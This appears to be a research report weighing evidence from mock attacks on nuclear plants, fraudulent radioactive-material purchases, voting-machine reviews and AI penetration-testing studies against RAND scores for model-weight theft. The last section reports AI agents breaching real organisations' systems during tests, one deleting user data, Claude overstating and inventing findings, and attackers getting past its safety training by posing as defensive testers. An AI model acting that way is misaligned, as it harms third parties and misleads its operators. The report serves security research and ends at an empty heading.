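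When the NRC strengthened the specification in 2003, it described the result as the largest threat that a private guard force could reasonably be expected to repel, so the specification is not an estimate of the worst attack that could happen. A rule from 1967 exempts plants from defending against foreign states, and the NRC also left out attacks by aircraft. Critics say it omits weapons terrorists commonly use, such as rocket-propelled grenades. A plant that wins its exercises has therefore shown it can stop attackers up to a limit that depends partly on what the NRC can ask of a private company.

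Power plants have to prevent sabotage. Two fuel facilities, in Virginia and Tennessee, must also prevent the theft of uranium or plutonium, which is closer to stealing model weights than sabotage is. The NRC tested one of the two facilities in 2025, but its public figures combine that result with the power plants' results.

### How a mock attack runs

The mock attackers get a great deal of inside help. According to the NRC, its inspectors spend a week at the plant, where they tour the site, study the defence plan and rehearse attacks on paper. Military special operations staff then advise them as they write scenarios that target the weaknesses they found. Over the next two weeks, the mock attackers plan and rehearse, while the plant's management prepares instructions for the controllers who supervise the exercise. Management may also object to any part of a scenario that it considers unrealistic.

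The guards taking part don't know the scenario, but they know the attack will come within a particular period of several hours. Both sides carry weapons that fire blanks and laser pulses, and sensors on their bodies register hits. The players simulate explosions and barrier breaches. A separate squad of guards protects the plant during the exercise.

The attackers aim to destroy a "target set", a minimum combination of equipment whose loss would probably lead to serious damage to the reactor core or the spent fuel. NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors*, which covers 2025, lists four possible results for an exercise. An exercise is "effective" if the guards carried out the defence properly and "ineffective" if they did not, which in practice means that the attackers destroyed the whole target set. It is "marginal" if the attackers destroyed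 only part of the set, and "indeterminate" if problems with the exercise made it impossible to tell who would have won.

This scoring suits sabotage better than theft. Attackers who must disable three pieces of equipment to cause a meltdown fail if they reach only one, but a thief may need to reach only one of three computers that hold the same weights.

### The record since 1991

Mock attackers did much better in the 1990s. Lyman's *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001* (2026) reports that 27 of the 57 plants tested by 1998 (47 percent) failed to stop them. Lyman works for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that has long criticised the NRC. GAO's *Oversight of Security at Commercial Nuclear Power Plants Needs to Be Strengthened* (2003) gives a lower figure, based on the reports from all 80 inspections between 1991 and September 2001. Guards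 lost at least one exercise in 29 of those inspections (36 percent).

If both counts are right and define failure the same way, only two of the last 23 inspections ended in failure. Such a sudden improvement seems unlikely, so the definitions probably differ. "Nearly half" fairly describes the results up to 1998, but not those for the whole decade.

| Period | Inspections | Exercises the attackers won | Share of inspections with a win |
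|---|---|---|---|
| 1991 to 2001 | 80 | Not published | 36% |
| Late 2004 to 2010 | 136 | 10 of about 400 | At most 7% |
| 2012 | 23 | 1 | 4% |
| 2024 | 19 | 0 of 38, with 4 indeterminate | 0% |
| 2025 | 18 | 2 of 33, with 1 marginal | At most 11% |

The figures for 2004 to 2010 come from Holt and Andrews. The 2012 figure comes from a later edition of the same report, the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Power Plant Security and Vulnerabilities*, and the last two rows come from the NRC's yearly reports. "At most" is used because the attackers may have won twice at the same plant. In 2025, three exercises were cancelled because of bad weather and a lapse in government funding.

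The attackers won eight exercises from 2018 to 2025, and never more than two in a year. They won two of the 71 exercises in the two most recent years, which puts their true success rate below about 9 percent. The main uncertainty is the indeterminate results. If all four from 2024 were counted as wins for the attackers, their success rate that year would be 11 percent instead of zero.

### Why the attackers win less often

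Easier tests probably don't explain most of the fall, because the tests became harder in several ways. Before 2001 the attackers were often off-duty guards or plant managers with no training in offensive tactics. (Lyman writes that the NRC supplied them, but both GAO and the NRC's inspector general found that the industry did.) The attackers usually carried rubber guns, so controllers had to guess who had been hit. The NRC never let them use every capability in the design basis threat. The official in charge told GAO that if it had, the attackers would have won too often, which might have ended the programme.

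Since 2004, trained teams with laser equipment have played the attackers, and the plants have had to prepare for a stronger threat. If guards lose less often to better attackers, the plants' defences have probably improved. Even Lyman accepts that security at the plants is significantly better than it was in the 1990s.

Plants had advance notice in both periods, so it doesn't explain the fall either. But it probably makes all the figures too low. Before 2001, plants had up to 12 months' warning, and many added guards, barriers or training to prepare. GAO found that 22 percent of the plants that did so lost at least one exercise, compared with 54 percent of those that relied on their normal defences.

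Some plants in the second group must have had extra guards too. An NRC official told GAO that in 52 of the first 55 inspections, plants used more guards than their security plans required, on average 80 percent more. That leaves at most 28 of the 80 inspections without extra guards, but GAO counted 35 with normal defences. Mixing the groups would usually make the effect of preparation look smaller than it was.

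The NRC banned temporary reinforcements in November 2000, but guards still know that a mock attack is coming. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, asked in its *Nuclear Plant Security Report for 2012* how the guards' 98 percent success rate would hold up against attackers who gave no notice. The NRC's *Frequently Asked Questions About Force-on-Force Security Exercises at Nuclear Power Plants* calls the exercises the most realistic evaluation short of an actual attack. The two positions are compatible, because the exercises can test how well guards fight without being a good test of whether they are paying attention on an ordinary night.

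Another concern is whether the mock attackers are independent. By September 2004 the industry had chosen Wackenhut, a company that guarded about half of the country's nuclear plants, to manage the mock attackers as well. In *NRC's Oversight of the Force-on-Force Program*, an investigation for the NRC's inspector general, Rivera, Raspa and Mulley (2006) found that the company had taken reasonable steps to separate the two sides but could not guarantee that no information passed between them. They also judged that NRC inspectors had adequate means of noticing if a scenario had leaked. Industry representatives, by contrast, had worried that a permanent team would become so skilled that it exceeded the design basis threat.

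The share of plants that fail also depends on the number of exercises per inspection, which fell from three to two, and in January 2026 to one. If the attackers win 5 percent of exercises, they will beat 14 percent of plants at least once in three exercises, 10 percent in two and 5 percent in one. The share of plants that fail can therefore drop by almost two-thirds without any improvement in security.

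### The end of NRC-run exercises

In April 2026 the NRC's commissioners decided to hand the exercises over to the plants. Under the decision, recorded in *Staff Requirements* (Safford, 2026), plants can help write the scenarios during the current three-year cycle. After that, the NRC will only observe one exercise at each plant, which the plant will run itself. The commissioners also approved a change in how inspectors describe results. *Recommendations for Revising the Security Baseline Inspection Program* (King, 2026), the staff paper behind the decision, proposed dropping the words "effective" and "ineffective" and noted that the yearly report to Congress would no longer include formal outcomes. The 2025 count may therefore be the last for a full year.

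King argued that the labels had encouraged a "win or lose" mindset and disputes over scenarios, and that time-outs and simulations can distort the outcome. Jeremy Groom, a senior NRC official, told Nuclear News (*NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs*, 2026) that involving plant staff would make the scenarios more realistic because they know their own buildings best, but that the NRC would still choose the target.

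Lyman, quoted in the Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Counter-Terrorism Inspections Weakened as NRC Loses Independence* (2026), called the future exercises a "stage-managed event" and compared them to professional wrestling. He also notes that the industry's trade association had asked the NRC to stop running the exercises itself, but the NRC's staff had not proposed this. The staff had reported that the exercises were still revealing weaknesses that inspectors could not find in a plant's written plans.

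Groom has a point about realism, since insiders may well think of attacks that outsiders would miss. But a plant has little reason to design an attack it expects to beat its own guards. The staff also plan to limit how many elements of the design basis threat a scenario can combine, using a scoring method the industry is developing, and to stop testing some tactics that are hard to simulate fairly. With these changes, a future series of successful defences would be much weaker evidence than the present one.

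Even the current record of mock attacks on nuclear sites provides little evidence about RAND's score of 1 for an armed break-in by attackers up to OC3. A nuclear plant has at least ten armed responders on duty, so attackers who fail there might still succeed at an office with a receptionist. The score is probably low because few criminals would be willing to try.

### The break-in at Y-12

The Department of Energy (DOE) guards its nuclear weapons sites separately from the NRC's plants, and in 2003 GAO considered DOE's exercises a better model than the NRC's. DOE officials told GAO that their exercises used attackers with offensive training, tested every capability in the design basis threat, and often went beyond it.

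On 28 July 2012, three peace activists, one of them an 82-year-old nun, broke into one of these sites, the Y-12 complex in Tennessee. According to *Y-12 Drops the Ball on Security Upgrades*, an article by the watchdog group POGO, they reached the building that holds most of the country's highly enriched uranium and sang there until a single guard arrived 20 minutes later. Guards had ignored the alarms because false alarms were routine and the cameras covering the area were broken. The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Inquiry into the Security Breach at the National Nuclear Security Administration's Y-12* (2012) found "troubling displays of ineptitude" in the response to alarms and failures to maintain critical equipment.

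The Y-12 intrusion exposes a gap in mock attacks. Guards who expect an attack within the next few hours won't dismiss an alarm as false, and managers who know the date can repair the cameras first, so the exercises don't test the failures that occurred at Y-12. False alarms also led staff to dismiss real ones in CISA's 2026 test of a government organisation. The activists at Y-12 did not enter the building or try to take anything, so this was not a complete theft, and one famous success cannot show how often such attempts work.

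A month later, DOE inspectors came to Y-12 to test the guards' knowledge of security procedures. On 29 August, the day before the written test, an inspector found a copy in a guard's patrol vehicle. Oak Ridge Today's *DOE inspector finds no evidence of cheating but questions testimony* (2012) reports that the test and its answers had reached many of the guard company's employees, including captains and lieutenants. DOE suspended the testing and rewrote the questions.

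The inspector general found no evidence that anyone had intended to cheat but doubted the testimony of those who denied it. Carelessness would have been enough to cause the leak. According to the DOE Office of Inspector General's *Special Report*, the email that sent out the test for comment contained no instructions to protect it, and DOE's rules on trusted agents did not mention written tests. The leak therefore doesn't show that guards also knew about mock attacks in advance, although DOE had accused Wackenhut of cheating in earlier ones. Any test that needs the target's cooperation carries the risk of a leak, including a red-team exercise at an AI developer.

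### Buying radioactive material with false papers

GAO has also tested whether someone could buy dangerous radioactive material. Its investigators tried to buy the sealed sources used in industrial equipment, not reactor fuel or weapons uranium. A terrorist could use these sources in a "dirty bomb", which spreads contamination with ordinary explosives. Buyers need a licence from the NRC or a state regulator.

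| GAO report | Getting a licence | Buying the material |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 | The NRC licensed one fake company; GAO withdrew a second application after state officials planned a visit | Two suppliers agreed to sell, based on an altered licence |
| 2016 | Regulators licensed one of three fake companies | Two suppliers agreed to sell |
| 2022 | GAO skipped this step and forged a licence | Two suppliers accepted payment and shipped the material |

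In 2007 the NRC issued the licence within about a month, without visiting the company. GAO's investigators then altered it to remove the limit on how much they could buy. The NRC then tightened its checks on unknown applicants, which may be why two of the three fake companies failed in 2016. The third got a licence, and GAO used it to get promises from two suppliers of enough material to reach a more dangerous category with stricter controls. In 2022 the investigators paid for two shipments and refused them on delivery, so the material went back to the sellers.

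Regulators stopped some of the fake companies, but suppliers stopped none of these purchases. For quantities of this size, suppliers did not have to ask the regulator whether a licence was genuine, so a forger could deal only with suppliers and avoid the regulators, who had become harder to fool.

GAO succeeded in all three operations, which gives a lower bound of 37 percent on its success rate. Counting the six sales separately would raise the bound above 60 percent, but GAO used much the same trick on both suppliers in each operation. The 37 percent bound would rule out a score of 1 on RAND's scale, provided that GAO had no unpublished failures. The closest of RAND's vectors is social engineering, which the experts scored 3 for amateurs and 5 for OC3 attackers, and the purchases are compatible with both scores.

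A forged licence for an industrial gauge won't get anyone reactor fuel, so the purchases did not offer a way around the guards at a power plant. An AI developer, however, may keep the same weights both in its own guarded data centre and on the servers of a cloud provider or business partner. If that company releases a copy to anyone with convincing papers, a thief can get the weights without getting past the developer's guards.

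## Expert reviews of certified voting systems

Reviewers of voting machines get the machine itself and often its source code, whereas the mock attackers at nuclear plants can study the defence plan. The machines had also passed an official examination, because American counties could only buy voting systems that the authorities had approved. The reviews therefore show what a few skilled people can find in a certified product. They can be compared with RAND's scores for OC3 attackers, which are 2 for code flaws in access control systems and 1 for defeating physical protections built into hardware.

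### What the certifiers missed

In 2006 three Princeton researchers, Feldman, Halderman and Felten, examined a Diebold touchscreen voting machine obtained from a private party. It ran a 2002 version of the software that the National Association of State Election Directors had certified. *Security Analysis of the Diebold AccuVote-TS Voting Machine* reports that anyone with a minute alone with the machine, or with a memory card that would later go into it, could install malicious software. The researchers built a program that moved votes between candidates and altered every log and counter to match. They also built a virus that spread on the memory cards poll workers use, so it could reach machines that were not on any network. A small locked door protected the card slot, but one of the researchers, who had only modest skill with locks, could reliably pick the lock in under ten seconds.

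The certification process also had weaknesses. *Project EVEREST* (Brunner, 2007), the official report of Ohio's secretary of state, notes that manufacturers chose and paid the laboratories that tested their systems. One testing company, Ciber, had helped certify more than half of all nationally qualified systems. In 2006 the federal election agency temporarily barred Ciber from testing new machines because it had not followed quality-control procedures and could not document that it was running all the required tests.

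Reviews that don't involve the certifiers can also miss a lot. In October 2006 a consultancy assessed the Sequoia voting system for Alameda County, California, and called it "inherently secure", partly because the polling-place machines did not run a publicly available operating system that attackers could study. The following summer a university team took control of the same type of machine. Vigna, Kemmerer and colleagues write in *Security Evaluation of the Sequoia Voting System* that the proprietary operating system had made their attack easier to develop, because its simple use of memory was easier to predict.

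### The California and Ohio reviews of 2007

Vigna and colleagues worked for California's secretary of state, who had commissioned a review of three voting systems. 43 of the state's 58 counties used these systems, according to UCSB, the team's university. Separate groups read the source code and attacked the machines. Ohio ran a similar study, EVEREST, that autumn.

| System | Reviewers | Main result |
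|---|---|---|
| Diebold, California | Six on source code; eight attackers, shared with Hart | A virus on one memory card could spread through a county |
| Hart, California | Four on source code; the attackers shared with Diebold | One voting machine could take over the county's computer and, through it, other machines |
| Sequoia, California | Eight on source code; eight attackers | Attackers bypassed the physical and software protections |
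| ES&S, Ohio | Seven on source code; eight attackers | Voters or poll workers could compromise machines and results |
| Premier (formerly Diebold), Ohio | Six for both tasks, shared with Hart | Old flaws remained, and the team found serious new ones |
| Hart, Ohio | The same six | Weak protection of election data, especially against insiders |

The California team sizes come from the lists in Wagner's *Report on the California top-to-bottom review*, a set of slides by one of the review's two leaders. The California Secretary of State's *Top-to-Bottom Review* page lists six or seven people for each source-code team, but both sources name the same 18 people in total.

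The Sequoia attackers had four weeks, from 12 June to 10 July. They did not need the source code for any of their attacks, because they could extract the machine's software and work out what it did. The state withdrew its approval of all three systems on 3 August and reapproved them the same day under stricter conditions.

In Ohio, three teams totaling 21 people had nine weeks to review voting systems. McDaniel, Butler and colleagues (2007), in *EVEREST*, report that the teams subverted every system they received, often in ways that nobody would be likely to detect, and learned how to do so within a few weeks. The teams might have found more with better support. Some equipment arrived only in November, the source code lacked several components, and the teams could not rebuild the manufacturers' software from it. Premier let them read the confidential parts of the California report only with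 a lawyer present and when their own review was almost over, and Hart never gave them access.

Ohio also hired a commercial company, MicroSolved, to attack the same three systems without source code. Brunner reports that it found serious vulnerabilities in all of them. Premier's system performed "well" when testers attacked it through its network connections, but "poorly" when they could touch the equipment or tamper with its files.

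Each team fits within OC3 in size and time spent. But the teams are not independent samples of that class, because some share members. The eight people who attacked Sequoia's system in California also attacked ES&S's in Ohio, and two of the Princeton researchers read Diebold's code for California. This overlap matters less for RAND's scores, which describe the most capable actor in each class, than it would for an estimate of what an average team can do.

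The reviewers defeated systems from all four manufacturers. If each manufacturer counts as one trial, four successes out of four put the true success rate above 47 percent, which would rule out scores of 1 and 2. But there are three reasons not to raise the two ratings on this evidence:

- The reviewers received the equipment, but an attacker would have to reach it first.
- The machines were weak targets. MicroSolved found that all three of Ohio's systems fell short of even the most basic security guidelines in industries such as finance and manufacturing, so an average company's access control system is probably harder to break.
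- There was little hardware protection to defeat. Vigna and colleagues found that Sequoia's machine had no secure hardware mechanism to stop it from running altered software, while RAND's experts assumed that the target had the protection in question.

The virus is also relevant to digital access to isolated networks, which scores 2 for OC3 attackers, because it shows that removable media can carry an attack between machines that aren't connected. However, it spread slowly. In the Diebold attack that Wagner describes, an infected card reaches the county's computers on election night, and those computers infect the polling-place machines before the next election. Stealing weights would also mean getting terabytes of data out, while the virus only had to bring in a small program.

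### Whether the reviewers had it too easy

California told its attackers to ignore any safeguards that depended on people following procedures, such as supervising the machines or checking seals. Bishop (2007) specifies in *Overview of Red Team Reports* that the teams compromised all three systems "under these conditions". Critics called the tests unrealistic. Blaze (2007), who had worked on Sequoia's source code, thought this unfair and replied that the teams succeeded because the built-in security mechanisms "simply don't work properly", not because the attackers had somehow cheated (quoted by Schneier in *More on the California Voting Machine Review*).

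Blaze's reply is convincing about the machines, but it doesn't show how often an attacker would get past the people around them. Ohio's study came closer to answering the critics because the state asked the reviewers to consider its actual election procedures. McDaniel and colleagues suggested procedures that would help, but in many cases they found no practical one that was adequate. They also argued that most of the attacks take seconds and require little privileged information, and that nobody should assume real attackers would be less capable than the reviewers.

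County election officials read the Ohio reports before publication. The group that assessed MicroSolved's work rated it highly but "did not feel that every hypothetical security attack was possible" against Hart's system. It also complained that the summary did not make clear whether a poll worker or other unauthorised person could repeat the attacks. This was a reasonable complaint, since a list of vulnerabilities may not show which flaws a voter could exploit in a minute and which would take a specialist a month. The academic teams had excluded the probability of an attack from their study, so neither they nor the officials had an estimate comparable to RAND's.

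The same objection applies more strongly to the Voting Village, an event at the DEF CON hacker conference where visitors try to break into voting machines. In DEF CON's report on the 2018 event, California's chief elections official, who thought it important to attend, agrees with colleagues that the conditions do not precisely reflect the real world, because nobody leaves voting machines open on tables for hours on election day. A success there is good evidence that a flaw exists and that people without official support can find it. But the results can't be used to calculate a breach rate, because the visitors have no fixed team size, time limit or list of attempts.

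### An open trial in Washington

The tests above did not include reaching the target. In 2010, Washington, D.C., let the public attack a live system over the internet. The city had developed a website for overseas voters to return their ballots, and it held a mock election shortly before it planned to use the site in a real one. The site was a pilot, so unlike the voting machines, it had not been through years of certified use.

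*Attacking the Washington, D.C. Internet Voting System* (Wolchok, Wustrow et al., 2012) describes how a team of four from the University of Michigan gained almost complete control of the election server within 48 hours of its going live. The source code was public, and after reading it for a few hours, the team found a flaw in how the site handled uploaded files. They replaced every vote and worked out how nearly all the voters had voted. Separately, they got into the network through a device that still had its default password, and watched the server room through two unprotected webcams.

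The network defences did little to prevent data theft. Firewalls blocked outgoing connections from the server, so the team fetched the data through the public website. An intrusion detection system monitored the traffic but could not decrypt the connections that carried the attack.

The officials did not notice the intrusion for nearly two business days, even though the team had made the site play the university's fight song to everyone who voted. They found out when someone on a mailing list asked what the song was. The city then dropped its plan to accept ballots through the website that November.

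An attack by four people over two days is well within OC3 and, apart from the headcount, within OC2 as well. The public code saved time, although Wolchok and colleagues argue that a motivated attacker could have managed without it, or could have obtained private code by bribing or hacking a developer. The trial is a single success against a new system, so it provides little evidence about success rates. It is more useful for showing how little serious testing an open trial can involve. The server's logs showed only a handful of attack attempts by other testers, all simple and unsuccessful, so without the Michigan team the city could truthfully have announced that nobody got in.

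Wolchok and colleagues suggest two reasons for the low turnout. The city announced the final start date only three days in advance, and it was unclear how far the law protected participants.

### Thousands of testers in Switzerland

Swiss Post, the national postal company, invited anyone to attack its new internet voting system from 25 February to 24 March 2019. An accredited body already attacks such systems as part of Swiss certification, and the Federal Chancellery's *Public intrusion test Swiss Post system 2019* explains that a public test adds many people. About 3,200 people from 137 countries took part. According to Swiss Post's *Ballot box not hacked, errors in the source code* (2019), they submitted 173 findings, of which the authorities and the company confirmed 16, all minor. Nobody got into the system or altered a vote.

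Swiss Post had also published the source code, as the law required. Researchers who read it submitted 84 findings, three of them critical. One concerned universal verifiability, which is supposed to let observers check that nobody has tampered with the votes. IPC's *Error in the source code discovered and rectified* (2019), a copy of a company announcement, says the flaw was in the certified code and that someone could have used it to manipulate votes without leaving proof. Another error affected an older system that four cantons had used since 2016, although Swiss Post ruled out any manipulation of past votes. The company withdrew its system from the votes planned for May.

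The two results are consistent. As Swiss Post pointed out, the verifiability flaw did not by itself let anyone into the system. To exploit it, an attacker would first have needed control of part of the system, which an insider might have but none of the 3,200 testers obtained. The test provided evidence about the outer defences, and the code review about what could happen if they failed. Similarly, a company that keeps out every participant in a public hacking contest learns little about the threat from its own employees.

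Even for the outer defences, the 3,200 participants can't be counted as 3,200 independent trials. If they could, the upper bound on each participant's chance of success would be about 0.1 percent. But many may have registered out of curiosity, and those who did attack probably tried many of the same things. If only 20 of them had the skill of the Michigan team and made serious, independent attempts, and all 20 failed, the upper bound for such an attacker would be 14 percent. With only five such attackers, it would be 45 percent, which is compatible with a RAND score of 3.

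Later tests had the same outcome. Swiss Post's *Publications and source code* page reports about 3,400 participants and no break-in in 2022. In 2023 the company offered up to 230,000 euros for a confirmed finding. That is a large reward, but only about half of the $500,000 that Nevo and colleagues give as an illustrative price for one browser flaw. Someone who held a flaw worth that much would have little reason to reveal it in a contest.

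Swiss Post's *Final report on the e-voting public intrusion test July 2024* (2024) gives a better idea of how many people really tried. It counts 146 internet addresses as the "most active participants", each with apparently more than 50 access attempts. One person can use several addresses, so there may have been even fewer active testers. Again nobody got in, and the company confirmed one minor finding. The repeated failures are some evidence that the system is secure, especially since the code had been open to outside researchers for years, and it would be surprising if an OC1 attacker could break in from outside. They are much weaker evidence that the system could keep out a patient OC3 team.

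### The dispute over Georgia's machines

In Georgia the argument about realistic conditions went to court. Voters there make their choices on a Dominion touchscreen, which prints a paper ballot with a barcode that a scanner counts. Plaintiffs suing the state got a court's permission to have one of the machines examined. In 2021 Drew Springall and J. Alex Halderman, who had also worked on the Princeton and Washington studies, reported that an attacker could install malicious software on the touchscreens and change the votes in the barcodes. The most serious attack spread from a county's central election computer to all of the county's touchscreens. In June 2022 CISA published an advisory that listed nine vulnerabilities in the machine and recommended prompt countermeasures. CISA also said it had no evidence that anyone had exploited the vulnerabilities in an election.

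Dominion then commissioned an assessment from MITRE, the organisation behind the ATT&CK catalogue. In July 2022, MITRE concluded that the attacks Halderman and Springall proposed were "operationally infeasible". It judged that most of them would affect only one device at a time, and so too few votes to matter, and that access controls would prevent the one that could spread. MITRE assumed that those controls were strict and effective.

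When the court released both reports in 2023, more than two dozen computer scientists and election security specialists asked MITRE to retract its assessment. They objected that it assumed election workers follow written procedures, when the main question was whether they do. Halderman and Springall added that MITRE had no access to the machine.

The assumption had already failed in at least one place. In January 2021, people working with allies of Donald Trump entered the election office of Coffee County, Georgia, with the help of local officials, and copied the voting software. The copies then circulated outside the government. This happened before MITRE wrote its assessment, but most of the details came out later. The incident showed that outsiders could get to the equipment when insiders cooperated and that attackers could study the software for as long as they liked, but not that anyone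 had used the vulnerabilities to change votes.

Georgia postponed the manufacturer's software update until after the 2024 election. In 2025 the judge ruled for the state because the plaintiffs lacked standing, meaning a personal injury that would entitle them to sue, so the courts did not decide whether the attacks were feasible.

RAND's experts did not make MITRE's assumption. Their scores include the probability that the weakness exists in an average company, where some employees prop doors open and some administrators forget to remove old accounts. The scores would be lower for nearly every vector if the experts had assumed that every employee followed the rules. One county's failure supports the critics' point that access controls can break down, but it does not justify assuming that an attacker could count on this in any county they chose.

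### From a flaw to a stolen election or a stolen model

None of these reviews found that anyone had tampered with a real election. That is weak reassurance for paperless machines like the one tested at Princeton, because the demonstration program left no trace in the machine's records. Where votes are also recorded on paper, officials can compare a sample of the paper records with the electronic count. Vigna and colleagues devised ways around this check, such as printing a false choice and relying on most voters not to check it, but a large fraud would need many voters to miss the change.

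To change an election result, an attacker needs access to a machine or memory card, a way to affect enough votes, a race close enough for those votes to matter, and an audit that misses the change. The reviews mostly tested what an attacker could do once they had access, so a team can succeed against every machine it receives even though the chance of a changed election remains low.

After the break-in, stealing weights takes fewer steps than tampering with votes. The thief needs only one complete copy, and discovering the theft in an audit a week later does not bring the weights back. Breaking in is probably much harder, though, because AI developers do not send their servers home with staff, whereas Feldman and colleagues describe a widespread practice of sending voting machines home with poll workers the night before an election.

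The reviews may be most relevant to software that an AI developer writes for itself, such as a custom system that controls which employees and programs can read the weights. Like the voting machines of 2007, such a system may have passed an internal or paid assessment even though few skilled outsiders have tried to break it. The commercial login products that an average company uses have had far more scrutiny, so RAND's score of 2 for code flaws could be about right for them but too low for the custom system.

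## AI agents as penetration testers and AI developers as targets

The people who broke the voting machines were few but unusually skilled, and AI has since made that kind of skill much easier to obtain. RAND's scores describe what each attacker class could do in 2024. If AI agents, which are programs that use an AI model and software tools to carry out long tasks, let one professional do the work of ten, an OC2 attacker might now perform like an OC3 attacker. The OC2 attacker's score for finding and exploiting individual zero-days would then rise from 2 to 4, and the score for expanding illegitimate access would rise from 3 to 5.

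### Agents and professionals on the same network

*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) describes how AI agents and ten professionals tested a large university's live computer science networks, which had about 8,000 machines. Everyone received an account with a student's permissions. The professionals had up to ten hours of active work within four days. The researchers ran two versions of their system, ARTEMIS, for 16 hours each but scored only the first ten hours. In ARTEMIS, one AI model supervises a changing group of other agents, and a separate component checks each flaw they report.

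One version of ARTEMIS came second among the 15 ranked entrants, ahead of nine of the ten professionals. Nine of its 11 reported flaws were valid. It cost $59 an hour, about the same as the $60 that Lin and colleagues give for an average American penetration tester. Another version, which cost $18 an hour, came seventh, and six of its 11 reported flaws were valid. The study's abstract mentions both the second place and the $18 price, which belong to different versions.

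The scoring gave extra credit for technical difficulty, which wouldn't matter to a thief, but the better version would still have come second on severity alone. Its 16-hour run cost $944, within an amateur's $1,000 budget, and the researchers have published the code.

This doesn't mean that an amateur could do the same to any company. The university's IT staff knew about the test and approved suspicious actions that they would normally have stopped. Everyone also started with accounts that an outsider would have to obtain. The network was fairly easy to attack, since every professional found at least one critical flaw that gave system or administrator access. Ten successes out of ten would normally rule out scores of 1 to 3, but these ten people attacked the same network and most of them found the same two flaws, so the result is closer to one success than to ten.

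ARTEMIS made more false reports than the professionals. It also missed a serious flaw that eight of them found, because it could not easily use a graphical interface. But it broke into an old server that the professionals had given up on when their browsers refused to load its page. When the researchers gave the cheaper version hints about four flaws it had missed, it found all four, so its main weakness seems to have been identifying where to look.

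Two of the other agent systems refused the task. ARTEMIS used the same underlying models but met no refusals, so a model's refusals did little to stop someone who could build a different system around it.

### Simulated corporate networks

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on purpose-built networks. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* describes two of them, a corporate network that requires 32 steps to take over and an industrial control system that requires seven. AISI compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. Performance rose by about the same amount each time AISI multiplied the computing power for an attempt by the same factor, with no sign of a plateau. An attacker can therefore get better results from the same model by spending more on computing power.

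Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, was the first model to take over the whole corporate network. It succeeded in three of ten attempts, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*. The same article reports that a later version succeeded in six of ten, and that AISI estimates a human expert would need about 20 hours for the same attack. Anthropic has developed newer models since, so the best current success rate is probably higher.

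The difference between three and six successes could be luck. If the two versions were equally good, the later one would still do at least this much better almost one time in five. The longer trend is firmer evidence of improvement. ITPro's *AI is getting better at security* quotes AISI's estimate from February 2026 that the length of cyber tasks that models could complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that pace, the tasks would become more than 30 times as long in two years. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded the estimated trend.

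The simulated networks had no active defenders and no security monitoring. Real defenders can also miss an intruder, as when a federal agency's security centre failed to notice CISA's red team for five months. But the water utility that CISA tested in 2026 isolated each infected workstation within 20 minutes, and an agent that needs many tries at a step gives defenders more activity to notice. The six successes in ten were achieved with nobody looking for the intruder, and they are compatible with any RAND score from 2 to 5.

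### A campaign that AI mostly carried out

Criminals and spies who use AI agents face defenders. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic, which detected the campaign in mid-September 2025, estimates that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and a human operator for two to ten minutes. The group relied overwhelmingly on open-source tools, and it got around Claude's safety training by pretending to be security companies doing defensive tests.

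Anthropic confirmed only "a handful" of successful intrusions. If that means three to six, the success rate was 10 to 20 percent, or a 1 on RAND's scale. RAND's experts gave OC4 state attackers a 5 for several common methods, so they would have expected such a group to break into most ordinary companies.

There are several reasons not to lower the ratings because of this. Anthropic began banning the group's accounts during the campaign, and it could see only what the group did with Claude. Some targets were probably better protected than RAND's average company. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, for example by reporting passwords that did not work, so the operators had to check its results. The models of late 2026 are much better at this work.

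A low success rate matters less to an attacker who can try 30 targets at once than to one who wants the weights of a leading AI model, which only a few companies have. But part of the campaign resembled the last stages of weight theft. At one technology company, Claude searched the databases, extracted data and identified what was proprietary, and the humans then approved what to take.

### Test agents in other organisations' systems

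Before releasing a model, developers test how well it can hack, usually with its safeguards switched off. In 2026, models in several of these tests reached real systems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a review of 141,006 test runs found three cases in which Claude had entered the systems of real organisations. Anthropic's alignment assessment in September added a fourth case, from January, and reported that a search of about 481 million transcripts found no other case as severe. The developers had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected.

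| Organisation entered | AI agents | What they reached |
|---|---|---|
| Company with the same name as a fictional target | Claude Opus 4.7, four separate runs | Credentials and a database of real user data, some of which an agent deleted |
| Security company | Claude Mythos 5, one run | Credentials and a database |
| Company with no connection to the test | Internal Anthropic model, one run | An internet-facing application |
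| Third parties that Anthropic has not described | Early version of Claude Opus 4.6, one run | Unspecified systems |
| Hugging Face | About 700 agents, most of them using an internal OpenAI model | Many servers, production credentials and private code |

In each of Anthropic's cases, one agent worked alone for 10 to 34 hours. The better version of ARTEMIS cost $59 an hour. At that rate, 34 hours would cost about $2,000, well within an OC2 budget, although newer models may be priced differently. In the first three cases Anthropic reported, Claude used basic techniques against faults such as weak passwords. Anthropic reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed Claude's activity.

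These organisations had not volunteered, prepared or given anyone an account, so the incidents avoid some of the main weaknesses of penetration tests. But Anthropic searched its records for unauthorised access and doesn't say how many agents had internet access and failed to get into anything, so only the breaches are known. One agent scanned about 9,000 targets before it compromised one company. The incidents are good evidence that an attacker who will accept any victim can find one with little effort, but much weaker evidence about whether an attacker can breach a company chosen in advance.

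RAND's scores also account for whether an attacker is willing to go ahead, and AI models differ in how often they do. In Anthropic's simulation of one of the incidents, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, while two newer models did so about 30 percent of the time. A thief might therefore have more trouble getting a newer model to carry out an attack, unless the thief found a way around its training, as the espionage group did.

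### The attack on Hugging Face

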